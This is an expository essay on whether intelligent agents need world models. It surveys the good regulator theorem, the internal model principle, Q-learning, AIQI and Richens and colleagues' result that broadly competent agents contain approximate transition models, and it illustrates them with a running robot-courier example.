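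Dreyfus also argued that a system with a large store of facts has to find the ones that matter in the current situation, and if it uses further facts to do this, it has to find those as well. He argued that skilled people escape this regress because things already look important or unimportant to them. He didn't think Brooks had solved the problem, since Brooks's robots respond to fixed features of their surroundings and don't learn which features matter.

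In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin take the more radical position that spiders and human babies have minds without content. Like other enactivists, they explain minds by what organisms do in their surroundings rather than by internal representations. A state has content if it represents things as being a certain way, and so can be right or wrong. The number of rings in a tree varies with the tree's age, but the rings do not represent the tree as being any age, so they cannot be wrong. Hutto and Myin think the states of an animal's nervous system likewise vary with features of the world without representing them. In their view, content arises only with shared practices such as language.

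If Hutto and Myin are right, claim 2 is harder to defend than claim 1. A spider whose mental states have no content has no true beliefs, so any theory that requires true beliefs for intelligence would deny that the spider is intelligent. But a world model doesn't need content to support predictions. Tree rings let a scientist estimate the rainfall of past years whether or not they have content. Similarly, a nervous system could contain an implicit model even if none of its states represented the world as being a certain way.

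### Learning the value of moves

Engineers chose Herbert's reactions in advance, whereas a model-free learner acquires its own. The best-known method is Q-learning, which the British computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The number estimates how much reward will follow if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After every step it corrects the number:

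Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

- r is the reward it has just received, and s′ is the situation it has reached.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value among the actions a′ available in s′.
- γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
- α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the robot courier delivers only to the hospital. It gets a reward of 1 when it arrives and 0 for every other move, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. At junction 7 its best move is north, with a value of 0.50. It goes north and reaches junction 12, where the best move has a value of 0.80. The new estimate for going north is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, which is 0.22 above the old value, so the value rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522. If the wheel had slipped and left the courier at junction 7, the new estimate would have been 0 + 0.9 × 0.50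 = 0.45, and the value would have fallen to 0.495.

If north fails one time in ten and the value at junction 12 stays at 0.80, the value of going north will settle around 0.71. The failure rate affects this value but can't be worked out from it alone, because a street that never failed but led to a junction worth 0.79 would have the same value. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

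With 20 junctions and 5 moves, the courier stores 100 values instead of 2,000 probabilities. But if the destination changes from the hospital to the railway station, the courier may go the wrong way, because its values still measure progress towards the hospital. It has to relearn them, whereas a courier with the full model could replan.

Rats can show a similar rigidity. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then made the pellets repulsive by pairing them with a drug that causes sickness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing, as though their habit no longer depended on what the lever delivered.

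To be ready for any destination, the courier could keep a separate table for each one. Twenty tables of 100 values hold 2,000 values, as many as the model has entries. The equal totals do not prove that the tables contain the model. Both come from multiplying 20 × 20 × 5, and a list of the best moves for every destination needs only 400 entries. Richens and colleagues do prove that competence at many goals implies a model, using what can be inferred from an agent's choices.

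### A universal agent without an explicit model

AIXI and the other agents that theorists had proved optimal in very general environments all used explicit world models. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe the first one that doesn't, which they call AIQI. For each action it could take, AIQI predicts its own return, a weighted total of future rewards:

R = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

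Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after that, and so on. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the return in the same range. AIQI does not separately predict what it will observe.

AIQI starts with many hypotheses about how its returns depend on its history and its next action. After it observes the return that followed an action, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted this return well, as AIXI does with hypotheses about its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random. To keep the calculation finite, it counts rewards over a limited number of steps and rounds the total.

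Kim and Lee prove that, for any tolerance above zero, AIQI can be configured so that, with probability 1, its expected return eventually stays within that tolerance of the best possible. For γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, their conditions allow at most one random choice in 1,000 steps and require AIQI to count rewards over at least 66 steps. When the tolerance is below 0.25, AIXI and all other agents that never act at random fail to meet this standard in sufficiently broad classes of environments. A courier with a dogmatic prior may avoid the market street forever, but random choices would occasionally send it there.

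The proof assumes that one of AIQI's hypotheses correctly describes the returns it will get. Those returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee deal with this circularity with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. Like AIXI, this version of AIQI cannot be built.

The guarantee also sets no limit on how long learning takes, and it compares AIQI only with the best that is possible from its current position. If a random move drives the courier into a river, the theorem requires only that the courier eventually do as well as it can from there. Kim and Lee also construct cases in which an optimal policy can be learned from another agent's experience, but AIQI fails to learn it because it estimates how good each action is when followed by the other agent's usual behaviour.

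Kim and Lee conclude that optimal behaviour in the long run does not require an explicit world model. This refutes the version of claim 1 on which an explicit model is necessary, at least for ideal agents. They do not show that AIQI lacks an implicit model. Suppose its observations include delivery orders for any of the 20 junctions. Its predictions of its returns can be correct for every order only if they depend on which streets are reliable and where they lead.

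### Problems about absent and abstract things

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accepted that Brooks and van Gelder had described systems that work without representations, but denied that these were typical of intelligence. The governor is always in contact with its engine, and Herbert picked up cans that were within reach of its sensors. In "Doing without Representing?" (1994), Clark and Toribio called problems without such contact "representation-hungry". Some of them concern absent, distant or imaginary things, as when someone plans a holiday or wonders what would have happened on another road. Others concern abstract properties. A courier could pick out red parcels with a colour sensor, but no sensor detects which parcels are gifts, because gifts have no common appearance. The argument can be set out in four steps:

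1. To adjust its behaviour to something, a system needs a state that varies with that thing.
2. If the thing is present and has a recognisable appearance, the system's senses can supply this state.
3. If the thing is absent or abstract, they cannot.
4. Therefore a system that copes with absent or abstract things needs an inner state that stands in for them.

Even if the argument works, the inner state may fall well short of a world model. A desert ant that has wandered in search of food runs straight back to a nest it can't see. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and two colleagues attached stilts to the legs of ants at a feeding site. These ants ran too far on the way home, while ants with shortened legs stopped too soon. The ants evidently kept a record of distance that depended on their steps. The record was about a place they couldn't see, and it could be wrong, but it contained little more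 than the way home.

Enactivists deny that dealing with absent things raises a new problem. In "Representation-hunger reconsidered" (2014), Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin argue that if an organism can deal with a present object without representing it, the effects of past encounters may also enable it to deal with the object in its absence. If it does need to represent the present object, then representations are already necessary, and absent objects do not strengthen the case for them. Hutto and Myin explain simple forms of memory and imagination as the re-enactment of earlier perception. They accept that thought in language has content, so planning a holiday in words is not a counterexample to their view.

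This answer is more convincing for familiar things than for new combinations. A courier may have to make its first delivery to a junction on the morning workers close the usual street. It has no earlier trip of that kind to re-enact, so unless it goes back to trial and error, it needs information about where its other moves lead, whether or not that information counts as content.

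## The good regulator theorem and what it proves

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to prove mathematically something very close to claim 1. Both worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A regulator, in their sense, is anything that keeps an outcome steady, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower. They argued that a regulator needs a model, and that the brain must therefore model its environment. Engineers had previously treated models as one useful aid to building regulators.

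### The theorem and its proof

The set-up has three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies at random. R is the regulator's action, which may depend on S. Together they determine the outcome Z. Conant and Ashby considered calling a regulator successful if Z stays within a set of good outcomes, but for the proof they used entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy H(Z) measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is 0 bits if the same outcome always occurs and 1 bit if there are only two outcomes and they are equally likely. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

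In a simple example, the temperature outside a hut is 11, 21 or 31 °C, each a third of the time, and a regulator can warm the hut by 10 degrees, cool it by 10 degrees or do nothing. If the regulator cools the hut on hot days, does nothing on mild days and tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat, the hut is at 21 °C five times out of six and at 11 °C otherwise, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days instead, the hut is always at 21 °C and the entropy is zero.

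The proof generalises this example:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes.
2. It could then take the action with the more common outcome more often. This would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower the entropy.
3. But nothing has a lower entropy than an optimal regulator. So all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
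4. If it still varies its action in some state, it can settle on one of them without changing the outcome, which makes it simpler.
5. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes exactly one action in each state.

In the hut, the regulator heats when it is cold, does nothing when it is mild and cools when it is hot. This rule is a mapping from S to R. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions correspond to the system's states through this mapping. They compared a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains and a map of a subway, and found no natural boundary between models and everything else.

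### Why a mapping is not enough

A regulator can satisfy the theorem without responding to the system. Suppose the hut has a deep cellar that stays at 12 °C in all weathers unless someone turns on a heater. A regulator that always leaves the heater off achieves an entropy of zero. It takes the same action in cold, mild and hot weather, so it counts as a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes this objection. It also repeats an example of a useless thermostat that achieves very low entropy by almost always keeping a room at 350 °F (177 °C).

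The theorem also covers fewer regulators than its title suggests. If the hut had two identical coolers, a regulator could toss a coin to choose between them on hot days. The hut would still stay at 21 °C, but the weather would no longer determine the regulator's action. Conant and Ashby accept that such a regulator is optimal without being a model, but call it unnecessarily complex.

Even a mapping that responds to the weather is only a policy. The rule "heat when it is cold" does not include what would happen if the machine heated the hut on a hot day, so it is not a world model in the sense of claim 1. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state of the system perfectly, so a regulator that merely copied its input would qualify as a model.

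### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, raised this last objection and looked for conditions under which a regulator must store information about the system. He first let the regulator see only some evidence about the state, and measured success by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. The best regulator without needless variation then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state from the evidence and chose its action from those probabilities alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a similar result for entropy, but stresses that such results describe only behaviour, since a regulator could arrive at the same actions through a different internal process.

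Wentworth's main change was to give the regulator its goal only after it has received some evidence and stored something in memory. It must then act on the goal and what it stored, without going back to the evidence.

For example, suppose the robot courier passes a lift bridge at dawn and receives its first order an hour later. The bridge has a 70 per cent chance of being usable if the courier saw fog or a queue of lorries, and a 20 per cent chance if it saw a flashing light. For an order to the far bank, the bridge is the better route if this chance exceeds 50 per cent. The courier therefore has to remember whether it saw the light. It has no reason to remember which of the other two it saw, because both lead to the same choice whatever the order is.

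Wentworth's proof has the same two halves. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities, the same choices are best for both, so a memory that wastes no space stores them as the same state. If they imply different probabilities, and the best choice differs between them for some possible goal, the memory has to store them as different states. The states of the memory then correspond one to one with the sets of probabilities that the evidence can support.

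The result requires that the regulator decide optimally, that information arrive in at least two stages, that using memory carry a penalty, and that the later goals vary enough to separate any two sets of probabilities. If a third sign implied an 80 per cent chance, the courier would need to distinguish it from fog only if some order made the bridge worthwhile above, say, 75 per cent. If every order were for the near bank, the courier could forget the bridge altogether.

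Unlike the 1970 theorem, this one shows that the information is inside the regulator. But its conclusion can fail for a system with memory to spare. Block's lookup machine, which has a separate branch for every possible conversation, is an extreme case. The memory's contents also depend on what the unknown state is. If the state is only whether the bridge is usable today, the courier stores a record of the present. If it includes how often each street fails, the courier has to store what it has learned about where its moves lead, which is much closer to a world model.

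### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby distinguished between responding to the cause of a disturbance and responding to the error that results. A cow's skin senses cold air, and its body generates more heat before its blood cools. If the blood cools anyway, a centre in the brain responds to the drop. Conant and Ashby thought responding to error could never be perfect. Control theorists have shown that it can eventually remove the error completely, provided the disturbance follows a regular pattern and the controller can reproduce that pattern.

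Suppose a heater supplies half a kilowatt for every degree a room is below its target temperature. If the room needs one kilowatt to hold its temperature, it settles two degrees below the target, because the heater supplies a kilowatt only when the room is that cold. A response ten times as strong would reduce the error to 0.2 degrees, but not to zero. Watt's governor has the same weakness. Under a heavier load, the steam valve has to stay further open, so the governor's arms must hang lower, which happens only if the engine runs more slowly.

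Engineers solve this problem with an integrator, a device that adds up the error over time. The total sets the heater's power. It grows while the room is too cold and stays constant once the error reaches zero, just as the heat loss is constant. If the heat loss rose and fell every 24 hours, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period, much as Kelvin's tide predictor reproduced the periods of the tides.

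In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a general version of this for linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect. They called it the internal model principle. Suppose a controller eventually reduces the error to exactly zero, and still does so if the system's properties change slightly. It must then respond to the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance or the target. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, derives the copy for a much wider class of systems from four assumptions:

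- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually settles into a pattern that the outside process drives.
- In that pattern, the error is exactly zero.
- While the error is zero, nothing outside the controller affects it, so its present state alone determines its next one.
- Someone who watched only the controller's states could work out the state of the outside process.

While the error is zero, the controller's states follow one another without outside influence, but they still show what the outside process is doing. This is possible only if they go through a sequence that matches the sequence of states in the outside process.

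Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, regard the third assumption as strong. If there is random noise and the target allows a margin of error, a controller may have to keep reacting to stay within the margin, so it never runs on its own. The fourth assumption is easier to satisfy. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory article, points out that one can always meet it by treating two outside states as different only if they eventually lead to different states of the controller. The match between controller and world then depends partly on how the observer has labelled the world.

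The copy also lacks half of what claim 1 requires, because it predicts the disturbance but not the effects of the controller's own actions. The outside process it copies does not depend on what the controller does. For example, an oscillator that matches the daily cycle of heat loss contains no information about how the heater affects the room. Wonham himself writes that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence" and leaves learning and real problem-solving open.

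### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Many simple robots do their jobs with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers these robots too by changing what it means to have a model. In their sense, a system has a model if an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs, whether or not any part of it resembles the world.

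The observer treats the agent and its surroundings as two deterministic machines that affect each other step by step. She then picks a good set, the combinations of agent state and surroundings that she counts as success. Success may concern the surroundings, such as the temperature of a room, or the agent itself, such as its body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a regulating set, which the two machines never leave once they are in it.

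Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator can be read as having beliefs. In each internal state, the agent is read as believing that its surroundings are in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with that internal state. These beliefs change as a consistent reasoner's would. Such a reasoner works out what could happen next, rules out whatever is inconsistent with what it senses, and may forget some of what it knew.

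For example, suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. At every step the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then turns the heater on at 20 °C or below, turns it off at 24 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the heater is on at 20 °C, the room warms to 24 °C, the heater goes off, the room cools to 20 °C and the cycle repeats. The eight combinations of heater state and temperature in this cycle form a regulating set: "on" with 20, 21, 22 or 23 °C and "off" with 21, 22, 23 or 24 °C. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24 °C.

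Suppose the heater is on, and a reasoner believes the room is between 20 and 23 °C and knows that heating adds a degree. She expects 21 to 24 °C next. If the sensor does not register 24 °C or more, she can narrow this to 21 to 23 °C. The thermostat stays on, so its attributed belief is still 20 to 23 °C. That is vaguer than her belief but consistent with it, and the theory allows such forgetting. If the sensor registers 24 °C, she knows the room is at exactly that temperature. The thermostat switches to "off", and its attributed belief becomes 21 to 24 °C, which includes the actual temperature.

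Other readings work equally well. The regulating set could pair "on" with 19 to 24 °C and "off" with 20 to 25 °C, which gives the thermostat vaguer beliefs. The same thermostat would also keep a room in range if the room's temperature changed by two degrees per step, and an observer could then say the thermostat believes that heating adds two degrees. Nothing in the thermostat determines whether the figure is one or two, so no investigator could recover this part of the model from it.

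Virgo and colleagues accept that the interpretation depends partly on the observer. The observer decides what to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do and which regulating set explains its success, much as in Dennett's intentional stance. But the system has to behave in a way that fits those choices. If a thermostat were wired the wrong way round, it would drive the room out of range, and the observer would find no regulating set.

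The beliefs may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. Virgo and colleagues doubt that this reading of a doorstop is worth taking seriously. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, because her internal state changes as she learns more. Many systems lie in between.

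### Savage's theorem

The best-known derivation of as-if beliefs starts from preferences. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who can rank all the acts open to her, where an act gives an outcome for each possible state of the world. Her rankings must meet several conditions. For example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome must not affect which of the two she prefers. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and picked the act with the highest expected utility.

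Suppose a traveller is indifferent between winning £10 if a bridge is shut and winning £10 if she draws a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls out of 100. On Savage's theory, she gives the bridge a 30 per cent chance of being shut. Her preferences could satisfy all of the theory's conditions even if the bridge is shut nine days out of ten, because they need only be consistent with each other.

Savage's reading depends on an assumption about the traveller's values, much as Virgo and colleagues' reading depends on the observer's choices. Savage assumes that £10 is worth the same to her whether or not the bridge is shut. If the money is worth twice as much to her when it is shut, and p is her probability that it is, then she is indifferent when 2p = 0.3(1 + p). That makes p about 18 per cent rather than 30, but her choices between the two bets are the same in either case.

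### Consequences for claims 1 and 2

Virgo and colleagues' theorem supports claim 1 only in its as-if form, which even a doorstop satisfies. None of these theorems shows that an intelligent system needs an explicit model. Wentworth's comes closest to showing that it needs an implicit one, and his proof depends mainly on the variety of goals. The cellar regulator, the thermostat and the doorstop each have only one goal, so they can succeed while storing almost no information. Richens and colleagues also rely on varied goals, but they allow for suboptimal agents.

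The theorems give claim 2 less support than they seem to. The beliefs in Savage's theorem need not be true. Those in Virgo and colleagues' theorem are true as long as the system stays in the regulating set, but only because the observer derived them from the combinations in that set, so their accuracy is the circular kind that is inferred from success.

Wentworth's theorem and the internal model principle do require accuracy, but both also require perfect performance. The principle requires an exact copy of the disturbance because the error has to reach exactly zero. The stronger heater contains no such copy and leaves the room 0.2 degrees too cold, which most people would not notice.

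## Broad competence and the model it implies

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent succeeds reasonably often, though not always, at a wide range of goals, its policy alone determines an approximate table of transition probabilities. This implies that the robot courier cannot become good at enough different tasks without containing, in some form, the 2,000 numbers that describe its town. The result is the most direct argument for claim 1. It also bears on claim 2, because the table has to be roughly correct.

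### The agent and its goals

The theorem applies to environments like the courier's town, with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

A goal consists of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Each sub-goal specifies a state, an action or both, and whether the agent must achieve it now, at the next step or eventually, with no deadline. For example, "Eventually go north from junction 7, be at junction 12 at the next step, and eventually return to junction 1" has three sub-goals, so its goal depth n is 3. A goal can also offer alternative sequences of sub-goals. The agent succeeds by completing any one of them, and the goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest.

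Richens and colleagues treat the agent as a policy that picks an action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. It never picks at random. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If the best possible courier would complete a goal 60 per cent of the time, a courier with δ = 0.1 must complete it at least 54 per cent of the time. The same proportion must hold for every goal up to depth n. Unlike Savage's theorem, this one does not require consistent preferences, and it applies however the agent was built or trained.

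### The error bound

The policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P. For n greater than 1, the estimate satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With δ = 0.1, the largest possible errors are as follows:

| True probability P | Goal depth 11 | Goal depth 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.015 |

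An agent that can handle longer goals must contain a more accurate model, but halving the model's error requires goals about four times as long.

The bound applies even to mediocre agents. A courier with δ = 0.9 needs only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. For P = 0.5, its error is at most 0.22 at depth 101 and at most 0.071 at depth 1,001. The bound disappears only when δ = 1, which means the courier may fail some achievable goals completely.

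However, if an event is rare, with P at 0.01, the permitted error at depth 101 is larger than P itself, so a courier can meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. It might have an excellent record and still not know that a bridge it uses floods on one crossing in a hundred. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent, or one with limited goals, only needs to learn the more common transitions. This weakens the support for claim 2, because rare events can matter a lot.

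### How the first move reveals a probability

Suppose a questioner wants to know how often a move north from junction 7 takes the courier to junction 12. The true figure is 0.9, but she can observe only the courier's choices. She gives it a goal with two branches:

- Wait first. Then go north from junction 7 on 50 occasions and arrive at junction 12 at most k times.
- Go east first. Then go north from junction 7 on 50 occasions and arrive at junction 12 more than k times.

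The courier's first move commits it to one branch. It can always get back to junction 7 for the next attempt, and there is no time limit, so its success depends only on the 50 outcomes. Each attempt has two sub-goals and the first move adds one more, so the depth is 101.

If k is 44, the courier has a 38 per cent chance of success if it waits first and a 62 per cent chance if it goes east first. If k is 45, the chances are 57 per cent for waiting first and 43 per cent for going east first. A courier that always makes the better choice will therefore go east first when k is 44 or less and wait first when k is 45 or more. The questioner raises k one step at a time, sees the choice change at 45 and estimates the probability as 45/50 = 0.9.

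An imperfect courier may choose the worse branch, but only if that branch's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the better one. With δ = 0.1, the courier in this example still has to switch at 45. With δ = 0.5, it could first switch at 44, 45 or 46, so the estimate would lie between 0.88 and 0.92. In the general proof, too, the switch has to come near the median number of arrivals, which is always close to the average, and more attempts give a more precise estimate of P.

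The questioner needs only the first move, so she never has to watch the 50 attempts. The whole table takes 50 questions for each of the 2,000 transitions, or 100,000 in total. If she halves the range of k with each question instead of going through it step by step, she needs only about six questions per transition.

The method also shows why a courier can fail to learn about rare events. An outcome with a probability of 0.01 has a 61 per cent chance of never occurring in 50 attempts. The best bet is therefore that it will not occur, and a courier that thought the outcome impossible would bet the same way. Even a perfect courier would not bet differently until there were 69 attempts, which is a goal depth of 139.

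### What the goals test

These goals, which Richens and colleagues describe as simple either-or navigation tasks, require an agent to reason only about which branch is more likely to succeed. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls them bets. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that after the first move an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, as long as it takes the specified action whenever it is in the right place. It is not very surprising that an agent that bets well on every transition has information about every transition.

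Ordinary deliveries would not support the same conclusion. Since the goals have no deadlines, even a courier that wanders at random will eventually reach any junction, so its failure rate is zero. A more efficient courier could deliver to all 20 junctions using its list of 400 moves. The theorem does not imply that either courier needs anything more unless it must also choose well between uncertain plans.

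Choices of this kind are nevertheless common. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. It should look for the engineer if the repair is difficult, but attempt the repair if there is probably no engineer nearby. An agent that makes such choices well across many situations needs to know roughly how likely different actions are to work. The theorem uses artificial goals to isolate one probability at a time, whereas everyday choices depend on many at once and may reveal much less about each.

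The courier also has to choose its branch before making any of the 50 attempts. If it could try the street ten times before deciding, it could begin with no information about the town. The theorem therefore describes agents that already know their environment, not agents that start out ignorant and learn fast. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, so by his definition a system could be highly intelligent before the theorem applied to it. It would still have to acquire the information before it could meet the standard.

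### Agents with only immediate goals

At n = 1 the bound involves division by zero, so it gives no information about agents that can handle only single sub-goals. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that some of these agents don't need a model. They consider an agent that makes the best choice for every goal it must achieve at the next step, such as "be at junction 12 or junction 15 after this move".

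To choose well, this agent only has to know which move gives it the best chance. North may be the best way to reach junction 12 whether it works 90 per cent of the time or 30 per cent. The proof uses a town in which all moves from a given junction have the same probabilities. Every choice is then equally good, so whatever the agent chooses is consistent with such a town, and the probabilities in it can have any value from 0 to 1. The agent's choices therefore place no limit on any single transition probability.

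The courier's 20 junctions form more than a million different sets, and each set could be a goal for the next step. An agent could be perfect at all of these goals without a world model in the sense of claim 1, although its choices would show which moves are better than others. A variety of goals is therefore not enough to imply a world model. The goals must also require the agent to weigh longer courses of action, in which small differences in probability add up.

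### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the same size as the courier's town. Each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 recorded random steps, and then gave the agents either-or goals with maximum depths from 10 to 600.

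All the agents violated the theorem's main assumption. At every depth, they completely failed some goals that the best possible agent could have achieved. The method still worked. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For those trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because longer goals can't extract knowledge an agent doesn't have.

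However, every agent in the experiment had an explicit model, learned from its training records and used for planning. The method had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment does confirm that one can recover a model from behaviour. But these agents were already known to have models, so a test on model-free agents would have been more relevant to claim 1.

### Random choices and average performance

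The theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. A courier that tossed a coin to pick a branch would choose the better one half the time, so it would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, even if it knew nothing about the town's probabilities. Cifuentes therefore assumes that δ is below 0.5 and proves that agents that choose at random must then contain a model too. The guarantee for these agents is weaker. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the largest possible error is 0.12 instead of 0.075.

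Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. A phrase such as "at most 44 times out of 50" covers an enormous number of sequences of successes and failures. He replaces it with a choice between two sequences, such as one failure on the next attempt or s successes in a row. If a move fails one time in ten, the probability of 21 successes in a row is 0.109, and the probability of 22 is 0.098. A perfect courier will therefore switch from the run of successes to the single failure when s reaches 22. The questioner can tell from this switch alone that the move's chance of failure is between 0.099 and 0.103.

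Nayebi addresses the more serious problem that realistic agents fail some goals completely. He requires only that the agent's failure rate be low on average over the either-or goals, and he lets the agent choose randomly. This limits the average error in the recovered table, but the limit never drops below the average failure rate, however long the goals are. That is reasonable, because a courier could know nothing about one district and still have a good average. Under this more realistic assumption, competence still implies a model, but the model may have large gaps.

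### Agents that cannot see everything

Real agents rarely know the exact state of their surroundings, and Richens and colleagues left open what happens when part of that state is hidden. Cifuentes proves that his version of the theorem still holds in this case, even if every state looks the same to the agent.

He explains that the goals still refer to the true states. A blindfolded courier could pass through junction 7 and complete a sub-goal without knowing it. To do well, the courier has to know how likely the outcomes are when it moves at random, although it can't observe any of them. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a courier in a featureless world would need no information about the streets. The extension therefore depends on a demanding and rather artificial idea of success.

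Nayebi states the goals in terms of observations instead. The agent bets on whether it will observe an event if it carries out a series of actions. He shows that even if the agent makes all such bets perfectly, they may not reveal the probabilities it predicts, because the best bet is that the event will happen whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probabilities, a questioner has to ask the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and then vary the odds.

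An agent's success on simple bets can show something about what it must remember. Wentworth's conclusion about memory holds only for agents that decide perfectly. Nayebi proves a version for agents whose average failure rate is low enough. Such an agent must distinguish between two histories that end in the same observation if they clearly call for opposite bets. Nayebi stresses that this applies only to distinctions that the tasks test.

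### Changed environments and causes

A being with a perfect model of its town could still be helpless if the town changed. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that keep the same goal while their environment changes. Such agents need to know what causes what, as well as what tends to happen together.

Suppose an adviser checks a barometer every morning to decide whether to tell a farmer to cover the hay. Low air pressure lowers the reading and tends to bring rain. As long as nothing changes, the adviser needs only the correlation between the reading and the rain. But if somebody tampers with the barometer, a good adviser who hears of it should stop relying on the reading. If the pressure itself drops, she should expect rain. Her responses to many such changes would show that she treats pressure, not the barometer, as a cause of rain.

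Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes the best decision after each of a large set of changes, including random mixtures of them. They prove that its decisions are enough to work out the causal links and probabilities for everything that influences its success. The proof again relies on finding a switch, this time the mixture of changes at which a different decision becomes best. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition that the agent has to know how the immediate causes of success work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

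An imperfect agent yields an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall as long as the shortfall is small, and it may omit weak causal links. The method also fails in a few exceptional environments, such as one where a variable affects the spread of the results but not their average.

The theorem applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It covers the adviser, whose advice doesn't change the weather, but not the courier, whose moves determine where it will be next. It also requires the agent to adapt to an extremely wide range of changes. A person who copes with only a few familiar changes, such as a broken barometer, might manage with a separate rule for each.

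Richens and colleagues infer from the two results that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. The courier's table might record that a warning light and a lift bridge always change at the same moment. This is enough to plan any route, but it doesn't show which one controls the other. If an electrician disconnected the light, the courier would not know whether the bridge still worked.

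Even a perfect table can't answer every question about what would have happened after a different action. Suppose the courier goes north and its wheel slips. The table may list a 90 per cent chance of success for going north and 80 per cent for going east, but it doesn't show whether the courier would also have slipped going east. That depends on whether both failures have the same cause. Nayebi proves that, in general, such questions require more information than the transition probabilities contain. Broad competence over goals therefore implies a model that can predict the results of actions, but not necessarily one that can explain them.

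### Containing a model and using one

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they do not prove the agent uses this model to plan or for anything else. The title in the conference proceedings uses "need", but "contain", from the other version of the title, describes the result better.

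A small lookup table shows how large the difference can be. Suppose someone who knows the town writes down the best first move for each of the 100,000 questions above, along with the 400 moves that lead from any junction to any other. A courier that followed these lists would do as well as possible on every goal the questioner uses, so she could recover the town's approximate transition probabilities from its choices. But the courier itself could not use these probabilities. Given a new kind of goal, such as choosing between two routes that each have several unreliable streets, it would have no entry to look up. Someone else would have to extract the probabilities and work out the better route.

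Richens and colleagues write that learning a few simple tasks can imply enough knowledge, in principle, to generalise to any task. The lookup courier has that knowledge only in the sense that another system could extract it. They also state in their theorem that a general agent must have "learned" a model, but the proof uses no facts about learning, so it would apply equally to lists that came about by accident, like those Block imagined for his conversation machine.

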